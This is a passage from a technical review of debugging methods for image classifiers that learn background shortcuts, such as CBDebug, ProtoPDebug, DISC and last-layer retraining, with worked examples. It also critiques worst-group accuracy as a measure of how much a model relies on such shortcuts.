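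Dividing the image into regions doesn't explain most of SEG-MIL-CBM's lead. In a separate set of runs with a different image network, the full model reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3 percent. A version that treated the entire image as one region reached 68.7 percent, so the division added less than three points. It helped only with learned attention, since a version that averaged all regions equally reached 66.5 percent. Without the loss that ties the scores to CLIP's concepts, worst-group accuracy was 72.0 percent, so the robustness didn't depend on the concepts having their intended meaning.

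The background also still had considerable influence. In a variant whose attention depended only on concept scores, the background gaps were about 24 points for landbirds and 25 for waterbirds (calculated from its group accuracies). The network had first been fine-tuned on whole images and class labels, so it may already have learned the shortcut. Imperfect outlines are another likely cause. In the foreground-only version of the pixel test, accuracy was still 10.6 points higher for landbirds originally on land than for those originally on water. With roughly 390 images in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the outlines probably included some scenery.

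The gain was larger on Pawrious, a set of generated dog pictures that the same researchers built. In training, 90 percent of companion dogs are on snow and 90 percent of working dogs are in a jungle. SEG-MIL-CBM had a worst-group accuracy of 87.4 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for an ordinary network without concepts. Two CBMs that score whole images did worse than the ordinary network, with 46.7 percent for the label-free CBM and 19.3 percent for the post-hoc CBM. Generated dogs against uniform scenery may be easier to outline than birds, but the comparison doesn't test this.

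Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, restricts an ordinary network without concepts during training. The method measures how much each pixel affects the network's confidence, treats the most influential areas as foreground, and penalises variation in the network's sensitivity to the rest. On CUB, accuracy with ResNet-50 rose from 75.6 to 78.2 percent, and training took about 2.4 times as long. On three datasets, heatmaps of what the network responded to matched the boxes around the animals better by at most about one point of pixel accuracy on average.

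None of Shu's five datasets has deliberately misleading backgrounds, so these results don't show whether the method improves worst-group accuracy. It may not, because if a network already relies on water, the water is among its most influential areas, and the method would treat it as foreground. On photographs of pets, the selected area also covered 87 percent of the image, which leaves little background to suppress.

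## Refitting a model after concepts are removed

Refitting the final layer corrects the constant shift that removal can cause, but it normally uses the same photographs from which the model learned its shortcut. The background still predicts the class in those photographs, so refitting favors using the background as much as the original training did. Several methods therefore also change the training data or the loss.

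### How the shortcut comes back

Enouen and Galhotra removed the marked concepts from a post-hoc CBM for Waterbirds and refitted its final layer on the unchanged training set. Before removal, the five strongest concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake", and the five strongest for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After refitting, the top five included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. On MetaShift, where cats are mostly indoors, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as evidence for a cat.

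The penalty that keeps the final layer sparse makes such replacements likely. Suppose that the layer minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, and that the label and all concept scores have mean 0 and variance 1. With invented numbers, "beach" has a correlation of 0.9 with the label, "water" has one of 0.8, and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. "Beach" alone then gets a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. "Water" gets a non-zero weight only if its covariance with the remaining error exceeds 0.1, and that covariance is

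$$0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.08$$

While "beach" is in the model, "water" has zero weight, so it doesn't appear in the list of concepts in use. After "beach" is removed and the model is refit, the covariance is 0.8 and "water" gets a weight of 0.7.

A user could prevent this by marking the whole list of 533 concepts before the refit, but that takes much more reading. Even then, the refit could give more weight to bird concepts whose scores partly reflect water. PIP-Net can change even more during refitting, because Enouen and Galhotra fine-tune its whole network for 30 epochs, half the length of the original training with class labels. Its prototypes can therefore start responding to backgrounds that no one has marked.

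### CBDebug: from marked concepts to image weights

CBDebug (Enouen and Galhotra, ICLR 2026) removes the marked concepts from the classifier but still uses their scores as an indication of which training images contain water or forest. After the removal, it first records these scores for every training image, as a substitute for the missing background labels.

The second step gives each image a weight, chosen so that the marked scores no longer predict the class. The technique is called permutation weighting. It starts with a list that pairs each image's marked scores $v$ with its class $y$, and makes a copy in which the classes are in random order. A separate classifier then learns to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. If $p$ is its estimate of the probability that a pair comes from the shuffled list, the image gets the weight

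$$u = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The two lists are equally long, so with a perfect estimate this is the frequency of the pair in the shuffled list divided by its frequency in the real one:

$$u = \frac{P(v)\,P(y)}{P(v,y)}$$

Multiplying the real frequency $P(v,y)$ by $u$ leaves $P(v)P(y)$, a distribution in which the scores say nothing about the class.

One weight can be worked out by hand if the marked scores reveal the background perfectly. The standard Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have a land background. Shuffling the classes would put an average of

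$$\frac{1113 \times 3554}{4795} \approx 825$$

waterbirds on land, whereas the real data have 56. For such an image, $p = 825/(825+56) \approx 0.94$ and $u = 825/56 \approx 14.7$. The table gives the same calculation for every group, beside the average weights that Enouen and Galhotra report for one randomly selected user.

| Group | Real images | Expected after shuffling | Ideal weight | Reported average weight |
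|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,729 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 953 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 825 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 288 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

The reported weights are in the right order but less extreme, probably because the marked concepts only partly reveal the background. In the original data, 95 percent of landbirds and 5 percent of waterbirds are on land. The reported weights change these shares to about 88 and 39 percent, removing a little under half of the difference. The weights also depend somewhat on how the classifier is trained. Enouen and Galhotra averaged over five shuffles and used five-fold cross-validation, in which the classifier never scores images it was trained on. The average weight for waterbirds on land rose to 8.3 with ten folds and fell to 5.5 with two.

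Weighting also affects how the refit uses background information that remains in the kept concepts. If water raises the score for "duck-like body", the increase helps to predict the class in the original data. In perfectly weighted data, the increase would only cause errors, so the refit would favour concepts that water does not affect, or combinations in which the effects of water cancel.

Reweighting could not break the correlation in Waterbirds-100, because that dataset has no waterbirds on land to weight more heavily. Even on the standard version, reweighting relies heavily on 56 images of waterbirds on land. If about 7 percent of them are mislabelled landbirds, as in the waterbird class overall, then roughly four mislabelled images get some of the largest weights.

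### Mixing in pictures of the shortcut

Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that a few very large weights can make training unstable. Their third step therefore adds spurious content to images with low weights, which are usually the ones that fit the shortcut. The probability of altering an image is

$$p_{\text{aug}} = \left(\frac{u_{\max}-u}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is 2 on most datasets. If every image had its group's reported average weight, the method would alter all waterbirds on water, 85 percent of landbirds on land, 42 percent of landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. In practice, the largest weight belongs to a single image and is probably well above 7.1, which raises the other probabilities.

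For a post-hoc CBM, the method blends the original image (75 percent) with a generated picture of a marked concept (25 percent). For example, a photo of a waterbird on a lake might get a faint layer of bamboo. For PIP-Net, the method pastes five patches into the image, each chosen from the ten patches that most activate a marked prototype. The altered images keep their original class labels.

The method chooses the marked concept at random, so the waterbird on a lake may just as easily get a picture of a beach, which still fits the shortcut. On average, the random pictures make the background less predictive of the class, but less efficiently than if every waterbird got a land scene.

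Finally, the model trains on the altered images, using each image's weight. This updates only the final linear layer of the post-hoc CBM, but the whole network of PIP-Net.

### Accuracy after people marked the concepts

Enouen and Galhotra used the six students' marks to compare removal alone, plain refitting and CBDebug. They also tested CBDebug's weighting and mixing steps separately. The students agreed far more often on image patches than on text concepts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three versions for the original model and over six sessions for the edits.

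| Model after | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Removal | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Removal and plain refitting | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
| Weighting only | 74.2 ± 4.8 | 56.1 ± 1.3 | 55.6 ± 15.2 | 87.3 ± 1.8 |
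| Mixing only | 75.5 ± 2.9 | 55.6 ± 3.3 | 25.9 ± 11.4 | 86.3 ± 4.5 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Removing concepts helped PIP-Net slightly and hurt the post-hoc CBM on both datasets. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc CBM, which uses far fewer concepts than PIP-Net, had relied on the dominant shortcut instead of useful concepts.

The constant shift is another likely cause. CLIP scores are far from zero on every image, whereas a PIP-Net prototype scores close to zero where there is no match. Plain refitting corrects the shift, and it returned the post-hoc CBM on MetaShift almost exactly to its original accuracy. It also reduced the standard deviation between sessions from 15.0 to 2.7 points on MetaShift and from 15.8 to 6.4 on Waterbirds. One would expect this if each student's choice of concepts had shifted the balance between the classes by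 a different amount. Refitting only the bias would have separated this explanation from the other one, but the experiments don't include it.

On Waterbirds, plain refitting raised the post-hoc CBM's accuracy 7.4 points above its original level, so the replacement concepts did not restore the whole shortcut. Bénard and colleagues also found a gain from refitting on bird concepts. For PIP-Net, plain refitting did slightly worse than removal alone, though the differences are within the spread.

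CBDebug had the highest worst-group accuracy in three of the four columns. Its largest gain in these tests, 26.1 points for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, is the least certain. If the six sessions were independent, the mean of 51.9 would have a standard error of 6.6 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because pairs of sessions started from the same model. A single use of the method could easily give a result 16 points above or below the mean. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge this variation as a limitation.

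On Waterbirds, overall accuracy rose from 92.3 to 93.7 percent for PIP-Net and from 63.5 to 73.6 percent for the post-hoc CBM. On MetaShift, it rose slightly for both models.

For the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, weighting alone did better than the full method. Mixing alone did worse than plain refitting there, although it helped PIP-Net. This may be because PIP-Net can adjust its image network to the pasted patches, while CLIP is frozen and has to score blended pictures unlike most of its training images.

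The concept lists after CBDebug are cleaner than those after plain refitting, but not entirely convincing. The strongest concepts for waterbirds were "duck-like body", "hooked seabird beak", "orange wings", "orange eyes" and "orange nape". As Enouen and Galhotra point out, all of these describe birds. But orange wings and napes are hardly typical of waterbirds, so the scores may reflect something else in the pictures. On MetaShift, "bird" became one of the five strongest concepts for cats.

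### Automated marking, CelebA and ISIC

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the tests on the post-hoc CBM, using GPT-3.5-turbo to mark the concepts, and added the CelebA and ISIC datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, except for the CelebA average and for ISIC, where the measure is AUROC times 100.

| Model after | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | CelebA average | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
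| No change | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 | 8.7 ± 0.9 | 76.2 ± 0.8 | 39.3 ± 3.7 |
| Removal | 2.5 ± 1.1 | 79.6 ± 12.7 | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 19.9 ± 9.1 | 41.7 ± 16.9 |
| Removal and plain refitting | 38.0 ± 5.5 | 83.0 ± 2.2 | 22.2 ± 5.9 | 79.9 ± 0.9 | 37.7 ± 5.9 |
| Weighting only | 61.9 ± 15.8 | 84.1 ± 5.2 | 53.3 ± 5.3 | 73.9 ± 5.4 | 52.6 ± 5.2 |
| Mixing only | 32.9 ± 6.7 | 84.4 ± 4.8 | 38.9 ± 12.6 | 71.5 ± 6.2 | 18.6 ± 8.1 |
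| CBDebug | 58.3 ± 6.0 | 87.5 ± 2.8 | 51.3 ± 3.9 | 68.7 ± 4.1 | 58.0 ± 11.6 |

When a language model marked the concepts to remove, removal alone left a worst-group accuracy of 2.5 percent on Waterbirds, lower than when students marked them. But plain refitting and CBDebug both did better with the language model's marks. The language model marked more concepts on average, which would explain both results. Deleting more concepts shifts the class scores further but leaves less background information for the refit to use.

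On CelebA, removal lowered average accuracy to 19.9 percent. If this is an average over images, it is close to what a model would score by labelling nearly everyone blond, since about 15 percent of the faces are blond. The original model had used "male face" and "blackness" as evidence for dark hair, so deleting such concepts could well have shifted its predictions towards "blond".

CBDebug raised CelebA's worst-group accuracy by 42.6 points, its largest gain on any dataset, but lowered average accuracy by 7.5 points. Weighting alone raised worst-group accuracy by 44.6 points and lowered average accuracy by only 2.3. Some of the new evidence for dark hair was again odd, including "granite", "mirror" and "house". For blond hair, both "less visible roots" and "more visible roots" were among the strongest concepts, so CLIP's scores for these phrases probably depend more on roots, or hair in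 general, than on how visible the roots are.

The ISIC task has seven potentially misleading artefacts, including rulers, hair, ink and gel bubbles. The original model's AUROC was 39.3, below the 50 expected from random ranking, so when comparing a benign lesion with a malignant one, it more often ranked the benign lesion as more dangerous. This can happen if artefacts associated with malignant lesions in training are associated with benign ones in the test set. CBDebug raised the AUROC by 18.7 points to 58.0, which is still weak, and its spread includes 50. Mixing alone made the ranking much worse. Enouen and Galhotra had already raised $\gamma$ to 5 on ISIC to alter fewer images, because generated textures could make medical photographs unrealistic.

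They also tested four values of $\gamma$ on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2 percent at $\gamma = 1$, 58.3 at 2, 58.9 at 5 and 62.5 at 10. These differences are well within the spread, and there is no sign that altering more images helps the post-hoc CBM. Their main results use $\gamma = 2$, which gave the lowest accuracy of the four, so they evidently did not choose it to maximise this score.

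### ProtoPDebug: forbidding particular prototypes

Another approach penalises the unwanted concepts without changing the training data. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) developed one such method, ProtoPDebug, in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*. It is designed for ProtoPNet, the prototype model that preceded PIP-Net. The user looks at the training images that most activate each prototype and marks any activation that falls on a shortcut. The method cuts out that part of the image and adds it to a set of forbidden examples, either for one class or for all classes. The user can also mark good examples to preserve.

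Fine-tuning then adds a forgetting loss to the usual training loss:

$$\ell_{\text{for}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}^y,\ f \in \mathcal{F}_y} \text{act}(p,f)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\mathcal{P}^y$ is the set of prototypes of class $y$, $\mathcal{F}_y$ is the set of its forbidden examples, and $\text{act}(p,f)$ increases as prototype $p$ gets closer to example $f$. The loss therefore pushes the prototype closest to a forbidden example away from that example. A corresponding remembering loss keeps prototypes close to the good examples.

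Bontempelli and colleagues first tested their method, ProtoPDebug, on five bird species, with a coloured square added to the training images of three. After the user had forbidden one example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a network trained without squares. A rival method that penalises prototypes for responding to irrelevant pixels did worse, even with a hand-drawn mask for every training image. Forbidding a concept affects every image that contains it, while a mask affects only one image. However, ProtoPDebug sometimes learned to respond to water, which the user had not forbidden.

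The same problem appeared with natural backgrounds. When the user forbade tree branches for one species, the network learned a prototype for a chain instead. The user accepted every prototype after two rounds of corrections. The average F1 score over the five species, which accounts for both missed birds and false alarms, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. In detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, repeated corrections raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54.

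Enouen and Galhotra applied ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss to PIP-Net and found no benefit. Worst-group accuracy was 71.6 percent on Waterbirds and 52.4 percent on MetaShift, almost the same as in the original model. However, their students marked each model only once and marked only bad concepts, whereas ProtoPDebug is designed for feedback after each round and can also use good examples. The test therefore doesn't show how the loss would have performed over several rounds. Because the loss works by changing the concepts, it can't be applied to a post-hoc CBM with a frozen concept layer.

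### DISC: a new search after every round

*Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduced DISC, a method that searches for replacement shortcuts during training. DISC trains an ordinary network using 224 named concepts, each with 200 generated pictures. CBDebug's blending step uses pictures from the same collection.

DISC first groups the images of each class by what an ordinarily trained network computes from them, which tends to separate cats indoors from cats outdoors. It combines groups from different classes into several "environments". For environment $j$, the matrix $M_j$ describes how the loss changes with the final-layer weights, and $v_i$ is the direction that represents concept $i$ in the network. The sensitivity of the concept is

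$$S_i = \text{Var}_j\left[(v_i \cdot M_j^{\top})_{y_i}\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the class most strongly associated with it. A bed may be useful evidence for a cat in one environment and not in another, so its sensitivity should be high, while a cat's shape should be about equally useful everywhere.

DISC then blends pictures of sensitive concepts into images of the other classes, for instance beds into pictures of dogs. This is more selective than CBDebug's random choice. DISC also recomputes the sensitivities in every epoch. When Wu and colleagues kept the initial sensitivities throughout training, the results were worse, and on two datasets reliance on other misleading concepts could increase while reliance on the first ones fell.

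Deleting "bamboo" and "forest" from the Waterbirds list, to test the effect of an incomplete concept list, changed the three most sensitive concepts for landbirds from "bamboo", "forest" and "flowerpot" to "canopy", "ground" and "plant". Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. This kind of substitution undermines plain refitting but helps here, because pictures of a canopy can break much of the same correlation as pictures of a forest.

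DISC reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7 for ordinary training and 90.6 for group DRO. But on this dataset Wu and colleagues also gave more weight to the rare groups, which requires group labels. Weighting alone reached 76.2 percent, about half of the gain over ordinary training. They also chose which categories of concepts to use for each dataset, and Enouen and Galhotra object that this requires knowledge of the task. Like weighting, DISC's search for shortcuts depends on exceptions in the training data. Wu and colleagues note that if every cat were on a bed, there would be no way to tell from the images whether the cat or the bed was the shortcut.

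### Last-layer retraining on balanced groups

Deep feature reweighting retrains only the final layer on balanced groups and doesn't identify the shortcut by name. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. On Waterbirds, they took the balanced set from the validation images. The smallest of the four groups there has about 133 images, so the balanced set has roughly 530. They repeated the fit on ten random selections and averaged the weights.

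The retrained network reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9 percent, compared with 74.9 percent for the same kind of network before retraining. Retraining can work only if the network has already learned to recognise the birds, and Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images on the usual background | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
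|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without mismatched images recognised the birds almost as well as the one trained on balanced data. Its errors came from the background's influence on the class scores. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird alone and a score for the background alone, so in principle one can reduce the background score without harming the bird score.

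The balance of the new data seems to matter more than the retraining. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that refitting on held-out images with the same imbalance as the training set did not improve on ordinary training, contrary to an earlier finding. Plain refitting of a CBM is similar, except that someone first removes some of the background concepts.

Balanced data doesn't guarantee that the shortcut is gone either. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining on medical images can raise worst-group accuracy while the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

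### What each method must be told

Which of these methods someone can use often depends on what information they have. The table shows what each method uses besides images and class labels, along with its worst-group accuracy on standard Waterbirds. The four PIP-Net results are comparable, but the last two rows use a different kind of network.

| Method | Additional information | Worst group, % |
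|---|---|---|
| JTT, on PIP-Net | None | 71.7 |
| Learning from Failure, on PIP-Net | None | 75.4 |
| ProtoPDebug, on PIP-Net | Examples of unwanted prototypes | 71.6 |
| CBDebug, on PIP-Net | A verdict on each prototype in use | 79.4 |
| DISC | A concept list with pictures, and training group labels on Waterbirds | 88.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Group labels for the validation images | 92.9 |

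*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) points out that deep feature reweighting needs far fewer group labels than group DRO, which needs one for every training image. But someone still has to know the shortcut and find enough images where it fails. With CBDebug, a user can discover the shortcut while reading the concepts and needs no labels for individual images. However, the quality of CBDebug's weights depends on the marked concepts. If none of them responds to the misleading feature, their scores can't be used to identify the images where the shortcut fails.

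JTT and Learning from Failure (LfF) use no feedback on concepts, so comparing against them shows whether the students' verdicts helped. Like JTT, LfF gives more weight to images that are difficult for a first model, but it trains that model in a way that strengthens its bias. Enouen and Galhotra chose the settings for both methods by average validation accuracy, without group labels.

On Waterbirds, JTT left PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, while LfF raised it by 3.5 points and CBDebug by 7.5. On MetaShift, JTT reached 51.9 percent, LfF 56.0 and CBDebug 57.3. CBDebug's lead over LfF on MetaShift is smaller than the spread between sessions, so the evidence that human feedback helps comes mainly from Waterbirds. Tuning may partly explain JTT's poor result, since its 86.7 percent given earlier came from an ordinary network with settings chosen using group labels. Enouen and Galhotra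 did not run JTT or LfF on the post-hoc CBM, where CBDebug's gain was largest.

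## What a change in worst-group accuracy shows about reliance

Papers rarely spell out how deletion tests support a claim about the original model. The reasoning is that if the model used the background through certain concepts, deleting them should raise accuracy on the mismatched groups and reduce it little on the matched groups. When accuracy changes in this way, papers conclude that the model used the background through those concepts.

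The conclusion doesn't follow logically, because something else could have caused the same change. The change can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

$$\frac{P(\text{used}\mid\text{change})}{P(\text{not used}\mid\text{change})} = \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{not used})} \times \frac{P(\text{change}\mid\text{used})}{P(\text{change}\mid\text{not used})}$$

For example, if a given change in worst-group accuracy follows 80 percent of concept deletions in models that use the background and 40 percent in models that don't, seeing it only doubles the odds that a model uses the background. Good control comparisons lower the second percentage.

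A model may have relied on the background even if deleting the background concept doesn't raise worst-group accuracy. In the "lake" example, the background decided the original answers, but setting the concept's weight to zero made the model classify every image as a landbird. Deletion raises worst-group accuracy only if the remaining concepts can recognise the birds, the threshold between the classes still suits those concepts, and no other concept supplies the same background information.

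### Worst-group accuracy as a measure of shortcut use

Many papers treat worst-group accuracy as a measure of how much a model relies on spurious features. According to *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy will be high if a model doesn't rely on these features. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) takes a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign of reliance. *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses the same difference to measure reliance.

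The difference between average and worst-group accuracy can be large even in a model that ignores the background. On the Waterbirds test set, the difference is 78 points for a classifier that labels every bird a landbird.

Some evidence supports worst-group accuracy as a measure of reliance. In *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), worst-group accuracy dropped when networks' internal representations carried a lot of information about the spurious feature, especially when they carried more information about it than about the class. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) compared accuracy on mismatched examples with a more direct test, in which they changed the spurious feature in synthetic text and observed the classifier's response. A score based on mismatched accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the size of that response.

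These results concern trained models, and training fits the decision threshold along with the other parameters. Deleting concepts can shift the threshold without refitting it, so worst-group accuracy may be a less reliable measure of reliance in edited models.

The score that Kumar and colleagues propose compares a model $f$ with a "clean" classifier that doesn't use the spurious feature:

$$\psi(f) = \left|\,1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_f(\text{mismatched})}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(\text{mismatched})}\right|$$

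Comparing the model with a clean classifier helps separate the effect of misleading backgrounds from the difficulty of recognising some birds on any background. In Rao and colleagues' ten-concept model, accuracy over all mismatched images was 68.2 percent before the edits and 83.2 percent after they left only bird concepts. If a clean classifier reached 90 percent, the score, which is the model's shortfall as a fraction of the clean classifier's accuracy, would fall from 0.24 to 0.08.

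Kumar and colleagues get a clean classifier by training on examples that all share one value of the spurious feature. On standard Waterbirds, one could use the 1,241 training images with water backgrounds, 184 of which show landbirds. This is impossible on Waterbirds-100 because every bird on water is a waterbird. Researchers would have to paste the birds onto new backgrounds.

### Accuracy and reliance can come apart

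Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, raised worst-group accuracy without changing a trained network's features or weights. They multiplied the network's output for each class by a constant, which they chose using validation images with group labels. When there are two classes and the outputs are probabilities, this only moves the decision threshold. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained network rose from 34.5 to 82.8 percent, more than twice the largest gain from deletion alone in the experiments on CBMs.

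On Waterbirds, the gain was only 5.3 points, from 76.3 to 81.6 percent. Moving the threshold to help waterbirds on land harms landbirds on water, which are also on a mismatched background. On CelebA, blond hair is the rarer class among both men and women, and the network's threshold for predicting "blond" was apparently too high. Giving the rarer class more weight in training, without using gender labels, raised worst-group accuracy to 70.6 percent on CelebA but left it at 76.1 percent on Waterbirds. A moved threshold is therefore a more serious alternative explanation on CelebA. CHOQOLATE's gain of about 14 points on CelebA may partly come from a threshold change, and worst-group accuracy alone can't rule that out.

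Class balance affects worst-group accuracy on other benchmarks too. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that simply balancing classes or groups could match more specialised methods. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* found that the choice of class-balancing method affected worst-group accuracy much more than average accuracy.

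Deletion can also lower worst-group accuracy while shrinking the background gaps. In Bénard and colleagues' Hoeffding CBM, deleting the background concepts without refitting lowered worst-group accuracy from 34.9 to 11.7 percent but shrank the gaps to 2.3 points for landbirds and 24.4 for waterbirds. From worst-group accuracy alone, the deletion would seem to have failed, but the smaller gaps suggest that the model relied much less on the background.

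The gaps exaggerate the improvement, because a moved threshold pushes accuracies towards 0 or 100 percent, where they have little room to differ. A rough estimate of this effect assumes that the class scores in every group are normally distributed with the same spread. If only the original model's threshold were moved, until the model recognised 97.7 percent of landbirds on water as the edited model did, the gaps would be 2.3 points for landbirds and about 28 for waterbirds. These are close to the gaps after deletion, even though moving the threshold does not change how much the model uses the background.

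Class scores can distinguish the two cases. Under the same assumption, the group accuracies imply that waterbirds on water originally scored 1.6 standard deviations higher on average than waterbirds on land. After the deletion, the difference was 0.8. For landbirds, it fell from about 2.5 to somewhere above 1.3. The exact value is hard to estimate because accuracy on land rounds to 100 percent. The background's influence probably decreased, but for landbirds perhaps by much less than the gap suggests. The actual class scores would be better evidence than these estimates, because sums of step-like curves may be far from normally distributed.

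### Sufficiency and necessity

Keeping only the bird concepts tests whether they are sufficient for the right answer, and removing only them tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same distinction for experiments that copy internal values between two runs of a language model. Copying a value from a normal run into a disrupted one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Copying a value from the disrupted run into the normal one tests whether the value it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour. They warn that neither result implies the other.

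Suppose that "gull" and "beach" each add 2 to a photograph's waterbird score, and the model answers "waterbird" if the total, including a bias term, is above zero. With a bias of −1, either concept is sufficient for that answer, so deleting only one leaves it unchanged. With a bias of −3, both concepts are necessary, so deleting either one changes the answer. The deletion tests give opposite results even though the concepts contribute equally in both models.

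The model with a bias of −1 is a case of overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes overdetermining causes as causes that contribute to an effect but aren't necessary for it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that deletion experiments systematically miss such causes. These experiments rely on a counterfactual theory of causation, which Mueller takes from the philosopher David Lewis. In this theory, an effect depends on a cause if both occur and the effect would not have occurred without the cause.

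On matched images, either the bird or the background is often enough to predict the correct label, so high accuracy on the matched groups after either edit is weak evidence about what the model used. On mismatched images, the prediction indicates whether the bird or the background mattered more, but not whether the other had any influence.

Neither edit alone shows what the intact model relied on. If keeping only the bird concepts raises accuracy on the mismatched groups, those concepts are sufficient for many correct answers. But the deleted units may have caused errors by adding a constant to every score, not by responding to the background. If removing the bird concepts lowers accuracy, they were necessary for many correct answers, but this doesn't show that the background determined the intact model's answers. The two edits are more informative together because general damage from deletion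 could explain a fall in accuracy but not a rise.

When researchers disable one component of a language model, others may partly compensate, which Heimersheim and Nanda call backup behaviour. In one study they cite, this made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. The final layer of a CBM can't adapt in this way unless someone refits it. Refitting can bring in substitute concepts, as when "water" replaced "beach" in Enouen and Galhotra's model. A test of what the original model relied on should therefore include results without refitting, even if refitting gives a better classifier.

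### Removing a concept the model never used

Kumar and colleagues found that removing a concept can damage a classifier that never used it. They trained text classifiers on examples with only one value of a concept, such as the author's gender, so the classifiers could not learn to rely on it. They then applied null-space projection. This method trains a second classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the text's vector, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats.

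The original classifiers didn't use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. But on the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to chance. The same happened on a task of detecting contradictions between sentences, whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data used for the removal. Amnesic probing, an existing method, takes a drop in accuracy after such removal as evidence that the model used the concept, which would have been the wrong conclusion here.

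The probe also learns features of the main task because they are correlated with the concept. Kumar and colleagues proved that this can happen even if the concept's own features predict the concept perfectly, because using both kinds of feature separates the examples by a wider margin.

A simplified bird classifier illustrates the effect. Let $m$ be 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let $p$ be 1 on water and −1 on land. The classifier uses only $m$. A perfect probe for water would use only $p$, but suppose that the trained probe uses $0.6m + 0.8p$. Projecting out this direction replaces $m$ with

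$$m' = 0.64m - 0.48p$$

Waterbirds now score 0.16 on water and 1.12 on land. If $m$ and $p$ also contain independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, accuracy rises from 84 to 92 percent on the mismatched groups and falls from 84 to 58 percent on the matched ones. Someone who looked only at the mismatched groups would conclude that the removal had corrected a shortcut, although the classifier never relied on one. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports both worst-group accuracy and accuracy on images where the shortcut agrees with the label, to check whether a correction harms images the classifier already got right.

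Deleting a concept by setting its final-layer weights to zero doesn't require a new probe, and it can't affect a model whose weights on that concept are already zero. But the concept scores may come from probes, as when Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained linear classifiers on labelled images to define some of their concepts. If most of the example pictures of lakes contained ducks, the "lake" concept could respond partly to ducks, and deleting it would remove evidence about the bird.

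Kumar and colleagues recommend checking that a removal method doesn't make a clean classifier start using the concept. For a CBM, one could fit a final layer to birds on random backgrounds and delete the same concepts from it. If accuracy changes as much as in the original model, the change is not good evidence that the original model used the background.

### Comparisons that test the rival explanations

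Deleting a concept's scores can change a linear model's accuracy by moving its decision threshold. If accuracy still changes when the balanced mean replaces each deleted score, the cause is the loss of the concept's variation between images. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an objection that mean values, like zeros, can be too far from the values a model produces. This objection matters less for a linear final layer.

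For a more thorough comparison, Seo and Han vary the threshold, plot worst-group accuracy against average accuracy, and measure the area under the curve of the best combinations. On CelebA, JTT scores 77.3 on this measure and ordinary training scores 83.0, although JTT's worst-group accuracy was more than twice that of ordinary training before the threshold was varied. If deleting concepts improves the whole curve, a change in threshold can't fully explain the improvement.

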